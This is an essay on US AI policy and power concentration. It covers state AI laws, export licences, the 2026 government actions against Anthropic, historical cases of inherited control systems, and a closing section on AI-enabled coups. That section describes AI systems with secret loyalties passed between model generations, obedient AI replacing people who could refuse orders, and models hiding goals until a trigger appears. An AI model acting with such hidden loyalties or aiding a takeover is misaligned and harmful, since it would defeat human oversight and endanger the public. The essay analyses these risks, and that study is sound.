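Gizmodo reports that the signed law includes the commission. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, doesn't mention one and describes a voluntary framework under the state's Government Operations Agency. Since the framework is voluntary, small developers don't have to pay for an assessment unless customers start to demand one. Careless large developers can also decline, so it is more plausible to complain that the law is weak than that it protects incumbents.

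OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing and made developers liable for harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Its successor, SB 53, mainly requires developers to disclose their safety procedures. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it in 2025, and OpenAI, which had argued against separate state rules, gave it a qualified welcome afterwards. The fuller duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Disclosure Requirements* (2025). This threshold spares smaller competitors, which is the opposite of what an incumbent seeking protection would want.

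Large companies have therefore found disclosure and voluntary audits easier to accept than compulsory tests and liability. This preference fits the interviewees' fear of weak rules better than it fits Stigler's account. Amodei's proposal is an exception, because it would bind Anthropic too.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and the president of OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page text calls for each company to have internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. It has no legal force, although President Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting with Trump but did not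 sign.

The accord names no common auditor and no testing method. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the companies will instead meet regularly to set standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up one of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". Passing an audit gives little assurance if the company helped to write a lax standard.

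Small developers bear no compliance costs for now, but the accord allows for its measures to become law later. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want their existing practices written into law so that competitors must match them. A company of twenty people would struggle to form an independent board committee. If Congress adopts the six companies' standards without a revenue threshold like SB 53's, the case for calling this capture will be much stronger than it is today.

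### Licences to sell chips to China

Export licences already let the US government decide who gets large amounts of computing power. It restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a powerful older chip. The following month the Commerce Department began reviewing applications for such sales case by case, instead of presuming they should be denied.

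Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions on exporting Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Shipments could not exceed half the number sold to American customers for domestic use, an outside laboratory had to test the chips in the United States, and buyers had to be screened. Chips that entered the United States on their way to China also faced a 25% tariff. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had agreed to give the US government 15% of the company's revenue from AI chip sales in China.

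Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026. At 15%, the US government's share would be $360 million. That is a small sum for the Treasury, but it gives the government a reason unrelated to security to approve sales. The payment also does not reduce any risk that China's army will use the chips.

Officials defended the sales on security grounds. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, said the sales would strengthen the American "technology ecosystem". Huang argued that shutting out American chip makers would help their Chinese competitors. China has restricted H200 imports to encourage the use of domestic chips, which weakens the hope that sales will keep it dependent on American ones. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

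The case against the sales is based on the chips' capability. Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025) cites a count by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which found that 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented AI chip clusters mainly used chips of the H200's generation. The approved buyers included Alibaba, which American agencies have since accused of distilling American models.

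Nvidia's influence on the decision is well documented, but the harm is disputed, so the sales meet only half of the definition of capture. The government also refused Nvidia's request to sell its newer Blackwell chips. If the critics are right, this mistake is harder to reverse than a bad licensing law of the kind Congress could undo by dismantling the Civil Aeronautics Board, because the Commerce Department cannot recall chips already running in a Chinese data centre.

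Chinese companies can also get around licences by buying chips smuggled through a third country or renting time on chips in a foreign data centre. Legal H200 sales make smuggling H200s less profitable but don't reduce demand for Blackwells. On 16 November 2026 the administration tightened its checks on exports to several countries and limited sales to data centres that plan to give Chinese companies remote access, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

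A day later Nvidia confirmed, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China. Company influence over export licences also creates a security risk, because a foreign intelligence service would have good reason to approach an executive who can influence a licensing decision.

### The regulator as shareholder

The government may also become a part-owner of the companies it regulates. Altman has proposed that it hold 5% of each leading American AI developer through an investment fund, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's Sam Altman proposes giving Trump administration 5% equity stake*. Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* reported that the treasury and commerce secretaries had discussed ways to hold such shares, but that nobody had decided. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, was also in charge of the export controls on Anthropic.

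If a government owned 5% of a company worth $1 trillion, a safety rule that cut the company's value by a tenth would reduce the government's $50 billion stake by $5 billion on paper. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) warns that companies might offer governments shares as political insurance against investigations and stricter rules.

The government already has an interest in every company's profits because it taxes them at 21%. It taxes newcomers too, so it doesn't need to care which company earns the money. If it owned shares only in today's leaders, it would lose money when a newcomer took their customers.

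Shares can also give officials power over a company. *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026) reports that the government took almost 10% of Intel in 2025 without a seat on the board. The government also has a special share in U.S. Steel, which it used to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Kalash would put any government shares in AI companies in a separate fund with little or no voting power, outside the ministries that regulate or buy AI. This would reduce officials' power over the companies, but the government would still gain whenever the shares rose.

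### Concentration without licences, and where the expertise is

Refusing to license AI would not by itself keep the industry open. Nvidia leads the AI chip market even though no law reserves that market for it, and few companies can afford a billion-dollar training run. Thierer points out that some of today's leading AI firms were unknown a few years ago, so the leaders can change, but there may still be only a few at any one time. Companies can also capture policy by blocking a rule, so a decentralist who fears their influence cannot treat the absence of regulation as proof that they have none.

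Regulators also need the industry's knowledge. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) observes that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to the dominant technology companies, which have their own interests. Anthropic says the June 2026 order against its Fable 5, for example, followed a finding by researchers at Amazon. Such information may be correct, but an official without technical staff cannot tell what a company has left out.

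Wei and colleagues recommend building expertise inside government and paying for research that does not depend on the companies. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already gives the US government part of this. When President Trump ordered a new voluntary review of future models in 2026, officials told the centre to stop its similar work while they set up the review.

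## The US government's orders against Anthropic in 2026

In spring 2026 the US government excluded Anthropic from defence work under laws on risky suppliers, after the company refused to drop two limits on military use. In June the government used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models, and Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. Both times the government acted without the law on testing and blocking AI models that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for.

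### The contract dispute with the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed, mostly from undisputed facts. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a version made for national security work. The usage policy for Claude Gov allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude Gov and had no technical means of enforcing the policy. The Pentagon was content with this arrangement at the time. It granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company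 an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon wanted Claude for a new internal platform and told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. For three months Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract terms with Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

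The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. The Pentagon objected to letting a supplier decide. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, likewise argued that the armed forces face uncertainty if an essential AI supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". The Pentagon's side also has a democratic argument, since voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. But the Pentagon could have kept control of its own operations by buying from another supplier.

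Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would label it a supply chain risk, a designation for suppliers whose products might expose the government to spying or sabotage. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on supplies needed for national defence, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Hegseth was thus threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Using the Act would have been state seizure by order, though the company would have stayed in private hands.

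Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even if unrelated to the military. He made a formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the following day.

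### Two courts and two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company challenged the designations in two courts. On 9 March it sued in San Francisco over one and asked the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, to review the other.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the government-wide ban and the first designation on 26 March. She put her order on hold for seven days to give the government time to appeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). The government had appealed by 2 April, as Anthropic (2026) noted in a later court brief, but the ban remained blocked.

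Lin gave her final judgment on 27 August, mostly in Anthropic's favour. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. By the time she ruled, the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access Claude Gov after delivery, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It still argued that it could not trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She pointed out that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after the designation and had told Anthropic "we are very close here", which is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage.

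According to MeriTalk, the ruling leaves the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means. It also covers eight other agencies that had stopped using Claude.

The D.C. Circuit was much more sympathetic to the government. On 8 April it declined to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. The judges thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). But they gave more weight to the military's choice of AI suppliers during the war with Iran, which had begun days after the dispute reached a crisis.

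On 25 September the court upheld the second designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The statute covers a supplier that may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it, and the majority held that manipulation need not be malicious. It was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority also concluded that the failed negotiations, not Anthropic's public criticism, had caused the designation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor who honestly enforces restrictions it has announced is not the kind of risk the law means.

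Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws, but they give conflicting accounts of why the government acted. Lin's account fits the evidence better. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" in his post, and Hegseth had talked of declaring its product essential only days before he declared it a danger. OpenAI's description of its own Pentagon contracts also supports Lin's account. In July, the company said they ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If that description is accurate, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI much like those for which it had blacklisted Anthropic. The exact terms may differ, though, for instance on who decides whether a use is allowed.

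The D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate" is linguistically plausible but very broad. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a cloud company that threatened to cut off service over unpaid bills would also be a supply chain risk. An AI developer that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests is controlling what the model will do for its customers, so under this reading its safety work could become a lawful ground for excluding it from defence contracts.

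On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. As of 20 November the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

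The courts have removed the broadest penalties against Anthropic. For now, the Pentagon cannot stop contractors from doing other business with the company, and the rest of the government is free to use Claude. But the Pentagon can still remove Claude from its own systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, which keeps Anthropic out of the defense market, where the dispute began.

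### The export controls of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against such use and was open to the public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to defend their systems.

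Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday, the government sent Anthropic an order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

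Export controls usually apply to things that leave the country, such as Nvidia's chips. But under the "deemed export" rule, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States also counts as exporting it to that person's country. An export order could therefore apply to sharing technology with a foreign engineer in San Francisco. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the export order against Anthropic the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Anthropic's statement refers to "national security authorities" but does not name the regulation.

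### Whether Amazon's finding justified the order

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a partner in Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic shares Mythos 5, so officials had good reason to take the report seriously. Anthropic does not explain how the report reached them.

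Officials argued that a trusted partner had got past the safeguards on one of the most capable hacking models in existence, and that hostile groups might do the same. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* mentions unconfirmed, anonymous claims that officials were worried about a group linked to China. Officials had apparently tried to persuade the company before issuing an order. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Officials who believe a model is dangerous have few options left once a quiet request fails. CIA director John Ratcliffe later compared the abilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons, and anyone who shares that view would not want to wait for a full technical review.

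Anthropic replied that the finding was narrow. Before the release, its own staff, the US and British governments and outside firms had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and none had found a method that unlocked the model's hacking abilities in general. Anthropic later tested other models on the most serious result in Amazon's report, and all of them could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic argued that if regulators recalled models for findings of this size, they would essentially stop every frontier laboratory from releasing new models.

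The company did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe model. It wanted the government to do so through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Anthropic ran these comparisons itself, with its most valuable product at stake. It also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This would be a damaging admission from the department that imposed the controls, but Anthropic is the only public source for it. On the evidence available, Amazon's finding looks too small to justify a worldwide shutdown. Officials could not have been sure of that on the first evening, and they might have defended a halt of a few days while CAISI repeated Amazon's work. A halt of two and a half weeks is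 harder to defend, unless they had evidence they have not shared.

In response to the pressure, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses harmless programming requests more often.

### The terms of release, and a request to OpenAI

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than a hundred American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

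Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with officials on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or if circumstances changed. Anthropic published a longer list of its own commitments, which included giving government testers early access to its models and their safeguards, assigning staff to work alongside the testers, and providing computing power for government research.

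These terms go well beyond the flaw that Amazon found. On 2 June Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme for developers to offer their most advanced models to the government up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. Four weeks later, Anthropic could hardly treat co-operation as voluntary, because the department that wanted it could reimpose the controls. Early testing may well be good policy, and Anthropic had supported it for years. But Congress had not voted for it, and a later commerce secretary could use the same threat to ask for something different.

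The government also put pressure on OpenAI, but through a request rather than an order. In late June, OpenAI complied by limiting its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners and delaying the public launch. Without an order, it had nothing to challenge in court. "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal," Sam Altman wrote on 26 June. OpenAI may have agreed that caution was sensible, since Altman complained only about the process. But it had also just seen the government force its main rival's best model offline, and may have feared similar treatment if it refused.

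### A brake that worked within hours

With one letter to Anthropic, the US government took a capability away from users worldwide within hours. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Advocates of a central brake on AI have wanted this kind of control, and the government achieved it without a treaty, inspectors or a raid on a data centre. This was possible only because Anthropic had kept the weights on servers it controlled.

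The power to halt an AI model can be worth having even if officials usually use it by mistake. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a halt costs the model's maker and customers $1 billion, and that when the danger is real, the halt prevents an attack costing $50 billion. Halts would then break even if officials were right one time in 50, so a halt is worthwhile whenever the chance of real danger is above 2%.

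That calculation assumes that the halt would prevent the attack. If Anthropic's tests are right, an attacker could have used Kimi K2.7, which the Commerce Department has no power to switch off, to get the results in Amazon's report. Stopping Fable 5 would then have had almost no benefit as far as this finding was concerned. To justify a halt, officials would need evidence of a danger specific to the model they halt, and they had a few weeks of Anthropic's co-operation in which to look for it.

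It also assumes that officials are trying to prevent an attack. Lin found that the same administration had punished the same company for its opinions only months earlier. The June order came from a different department, was based on a real technical report, and was withdrawn fairly soon. None of this suggests retaliation, but the letter gave no details, so outsiders could not rule it out. Critics of central control would expect that problem to recur, because keeping a dangerous flaw secret can also hide an official's bad motive.

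The order affected people whom the American government does not represent. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and argued that the European Union needed its own AI. Organisations that had been using Mythos 5 to defend their systems also lost access to it. Each time a government uses such a power, it gives foreign customers another reason to choose models it cannot shut off, including Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. If a government used the power often, each order would probably stop less AI use than the one before.

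### How fast the checks worked

Lin blocked the February ban 27 days after Trump announced it and 17 days after Anthropic sued. Her final ruling took six months. The D.C. Circuit expedited the case over the other designation but still took 200 days to rule, and it sided with the government.

Anthropic negotiated an end to the June controls in 18 days. If it had sued on the evening of 12 June and a judge had moved as fast as Judge Lin did in March, the ruling would have come on 29 June, a day before Commerce lifted the controls. A seven-day pause for an appeal would have delayed relief until July, so settling was quicker, and a company with a new flagship model offline would have found it hard to wait. But the government asked for early access to Anthropic's future models in return for lifting the controls, which a judge who found the order unlawful would not have done.

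Both sides were under commercial pressure. Customers could switch to Claude Opus 4.8 or to another company's model, which limited the harm to them and gave Anthropic a strong reason to settle. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, after investors had valued it at $965 billion in May. Bove points out that open hostility with the administration, or the risk that it might turn off Anthropic's models again, could hinder the sale. The Next Web notes that several outlets attributed the government's retreat to criticism from industry and fear of helping foreign rivals, though no official has said so. These pressures encouraged a quick deal but didn't resolve how serious a flaw should be before a government recalls a model.

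Both kinds of check depended on Anthropic being a private company with competitors. It could refuse the Pentagon's terms and go to court, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). A single national laboratory would have had no independent owner who could refuse or sue, and its users would have had no other American supplier. Having several laboratories gave much less protection against the order itself, because the Commerce Department could have sent the same letter to every American laboratory that Friday evening.

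## Control systems inherited by later governments

The export-control powers that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic will pass to the next president and later ones. A register, a licensing office or a national laboratory can outlast its founders, yet people tend to judge a safeguard by the intentions of those who propose it. Political inheritance occurs when a control system passes to a later government that its builders did not choose. The House of Commons ended press licensing in 1695 partly because of this danger. New rulers later inherited German radio and the Dutch population registers, but in both cases they inherited only part of what they needed and had to build the rest.

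### German radio in 1932 and 1933

In the 1920s, German radio consisted of regional companies partly owned by private investors. An umbrella company, the Reichs-Rundfunk-Gesellschaft (RRG), linked them, and the post office owned most of it. Governments kept the Communists, and to a lesser extent the Nazis, off the air because both parties wanted to overthrow the republic.

Franz von Papen, a conservative without a majority in parliament, became chancellor in June 1932. He let the Nazis broadcast during that summer's election campaign but still excluded the Communists, and he claimed regular airtime for his own government. His interior ministry drew up a reform that removed the private shareholders. The national government took 51% of the RRG and the states took 49%, and government commissioners supervised the programmes. Papen left office in December, and Hitler became chancellor on 30 January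 1933.

The Nazis therefore had no private owners to buy out or fight in court. One of the commissioners answered to the interior ministry, which a Nazi now ran. For the election of 5 March, the cabinet gave airtime only to the governing parties.

Papen had done only part of the work for the Nazis. Joseph Goebbels still needed several months to set up a propaganda ministry, take powers over radio from two other ministries, dismiss staff he did not trust and make the states give up their shares. The Nazis also met some resistance. On 15 February, four men in Stuttgart cut off a speech by Hitler by chopping through a cable.

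The Nazis would almost certainly have taken over radio even without Papen's reform. The post office already held a majority stake, and the Nazis went on to subdue the press, which was far more scattered, with about 4,700 newspapers. The new government shut the Communist and Social Democratic papers within weeks, and in October 1933 it passed a law that made editors answerable to the state. The reform probably saved Goebbels some lawsuits and some months, which mattered a good deal to him because they included an election.

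### The Dutch population registers

Before the Second World War, each of about a thousand Dutch municipalities kept a card on every resident for ordinary administration, and the card recorded the person's religion. A national inspectorate under Jacob Lentz had standardized the cards. Lentz also wanted everyone to carry an identity card, but in early 1940 the government refused because it thought the idea foreign to Dutch tradition. Germany invaded that May, and the occupiers adopted Lentz's design and required everyone aged 15 or over to carry the card.

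In January 1941 the German occupiers of the Netherlands ordered Jews, and anyone with a Jewish grandparent, to register with their municipality. About 160,000 did. Many must have known that the town hall already had their religion on file. Clerks marked the identity cards of Jews with a large J, and officials in Amsterdam drew a map with one dot for every ten Jewish residents. The deportations began in July 1942. About three quarters of the country's Jews were killed, compared with about 40% in Belgium and 25% in France.

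Historians generally accept that the registers and cards helped the Germans find people, but they disagree about how much of the difference in survival between countries this explains. William Seltzer and Margo Anderson, who studied the misuse of population data, considered registration an important factor. Marnix Croes found that survival rates differed widely between Dutch municipalities, although all of them used the same system. Other explanations include the strength of the SS in the occupation government and the cooperation of Dutch police and officials. The registers could still have increased deaths in every town without explaining why some towns lost more people than others. But a good register was not enough by itself, because people still had to make the arrests.

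On 27 March 1943 a resistance group dressed as policemen got into the Amsterdam registry, drugged the guards and set off explosives, destroying about 15% of the records. The Germans executed twelve of those involved. The attack probably saved many people, partly because officials could no longer check forged cards against the burned records. But the Germans had already deported roughly half of the people they would eventually take, and they had a second set of identity card records in The Hague, which British aircraft did not bomb until April 1944.

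The Dutch case suggests that dispersal alone is not enough. The registers were kept in a thousand town halls, but they had a common format and the clerks took orders from one administration, so the occupiers could use all of them at once.

### The argument about AI-enabled coups

Goebbels needed engineers and announcers, and the occupiers of the Netherlands needed clerks and police. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar think a future ruler might need hardly anyone. Their Forethought paper, *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), identifies three dangers from AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can also run robots. They acknowledge that this is far beyond the AI of 2025.

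Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, each of whom has a little power to obstruct him. AI systems could replace them and obey only him. Davidson and his colleagues do not expect such loyalty by default, because laws and public scrutiny would discourage it. But a head of state is usually the lawful commander of the armed forces and can plausibly ask for machines that follow his orders. It is also hard to specify what a machine should do when two authorities disagree about what is legal. In one scenario that Davidson and his colleagues describe, a military in a hurry buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first.

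AI systems could also have secret loyalties. The head of an AI company that had replaced its researchers with obedient AI could tell that AI to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would then make its successor loyal to him too, until some of these systems were running military equipment. An army that tested the equipment before buying it might not detect the loyalty, because it originated years earlier in a system the army never saw.

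The third danger is exclusive access. Rising costs may leave only a few frontier laboratories, or a government may merge them into one. Within a laboratory, managers may withhold the most dangerous abilities from the public and most employees, while the chief executive or a senior official insists on being an exception. That person could use the AI to plan a campaign, find gaps in the constitution or break into military systems, and could also hide how capable the AI was.

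Each danger makes the others worse. Someone with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to plant secret loyalties that nobody else had the tools to find. Forethought describes a single national project as a "single point of failure" because the army and the government would both depend on it and no rival would be capable enough to check its work. It advises governments to avoid centralisation unless they need it to reduce other risks, and accepts that a single project might be better protected against theft and under less pressure to hurry.

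### Why it matters who can refuse an order

Suppose that a coup needs the help of 1,000 people, and that each has an independent 1% chance of refusing or warning someone. At least one almost certainly will. If AI does most of the work and the plotters need only ten people, the chance that at least one will refuse or warn someone falls to about 10%. A thousand copies of one model would not replace the check that the missing people provided, because the copies have had the same training, and if one would carry out an order, the rest probably would too.

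People are not a dependable safeguard. Most of the Dutch officials ordered to register Jews complied. If an AI system reliably refused illegal orders, every copy would refuse them, which might be safer than relying on clerks. Forethought recommends training AI systems to refuse such orders. But whoever controls the laboratory, including a government that inherits it, can retrain the system to obey them.

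Little of this has happened yet. Over 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with only a few battalions. Researchers have trained models to hide a goal until a signal appears, although the 2025 paper calls such deception basic and easy to discover. Nobody has seen a secret loyalty pass from one generation of AI to the next, or robots replace an army. The argument also depends on one group getting well ahead of everyone else, which may not happen.

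### The 2026 proposals for public ownership

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders argued in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that the public should share the wealth from AI because the companies had built their models from humanity's collective knowledge. He also argued that a handful of billionaires should not decide the future of the technology "with virtually no democratic input". Under his proposal, the public would own half of each of the largest AI companies, with voting shares and board seats that would let it block harmful decisions.

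Sanders's bill covers companies with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI. Each would pay a one-time tax in newly issued stock, so a company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the government. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, his office estimated that an annual dividend of 5% would pay every American more than $1,000. According to Roll Call (2026), the bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Hajdari (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Donald Trump also want the public to have a stake, though they disagree with Sanders about its size.

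Bruce Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, want to turn the two companies into public agencies if investors abandon them. Institutions like the national laboratories would do the research under congressional supervision, and local or regional utilities would run the data centres. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, would use the Defense Production Act to take the companies without paying, which he calls a "sovereignty question".

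The democratic case is as serious here as it was in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The argument about coups also gives it some support. On that argument, company executives are the people most likely to plant secret loyalties, and a public director on the board might notice if they did.

### What a later president would receive

Some supporters of public ownership are uneasy about who would exercise it. Common Dreams (2026) reports that Senator Sanders, asked about Trump's interest in a public stake, said he had no great confidence that the president would do the right thing. Jacobin's *Don’t Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) warns that public ownership alone does not guarantee democracy. The Cato Institute (2026) argues similarly from the right that Republicans who accepted Trump's purchases of company shares had given the other side a tool to use more openly.

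The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* is meant to limit a president's control of the shares. A seven-member commission would vote the shares and have to publish its votes. No more than four members could come from one party. The president would choose each member from a list and could dismiss members only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Senate majority leader would submit four of the lists and the Speaker of the House three. A party that held both chambers would therefore write all seven lists, even though Sanders's office describes them as bipartisan. For five of the seats, the party's leaders would have to consult a senior member of the other party.

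The protection against dismissal may already be unenforceable. Eleven days after Sanders introduced the bill, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal in this way. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar bodies at will. The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve because of its "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI commission would not have. Lawyers could still argue that voting shares is different from regulating companies, a question no court has considered, but a president who wanted to control the commission's votes would have a good chance of succeeding.

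With half of the shares, the commission could block any decision that needs a majority, and with one ally among the other shareholders it could pass one. Nobody could sue its directors for putting public goals ahead of profit. Those goals include "public safety", which a president could interpret about as broadly as regulators have interpreted the "public interest" in broadcasting. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate competing companies, but in *An End to AI Competition?* the American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this ban when every director has the same goals.

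Congress could take the power back, but probably not easily. Justice Gorsuch noted in the FTC case that a president would probably veto a law that reduced his own powers, so Congress might need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him.

### How many people a takeover needs

Supporters of public control can answer that a determined government could seize private companies too. The examples of the German press and the Dutch town halls support this argument. But a comparison of the takeovers a future American president could attempt shows that some need more people and more steps than others.

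| What the president wants to command | Main steps | Who could refuse or delay |
|---|---|---|
| One national laboratory | Appoint a new director | The Senate, if it must approve; the staff |
| A commission with half the shares in every large company | Dismiss commissioners, appoint four allies, replace the directors | Courts, leaders in Congress, the Senate, other shareholders |
| Ten private laboratories | Order each one to comply and defend the orders in court | Ten boards and their staff, judges |
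| Published models with thousands of holders | Find and seize the copies, or the chips that run them | Every holder |

A government can stop a model far more easily than it can command one, as the June letter to Anthropic showed. To make a laboratory work for him, a president would need its weights, its data centres and people willing to run them. In February the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, but it did not carry out the threat.

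The comparison also depends on what the president wants the AI for. If he only needs a capable model, one cooperative laboratory is enough, and he is more likely to find one among ten. If he needs an ability that his opponents lack, he has to control or shut down the other nine too. The coup argument is mostly about the second case, so it favours keeping several laboratories, even though each has a chief executive who might attempt a coup himself.

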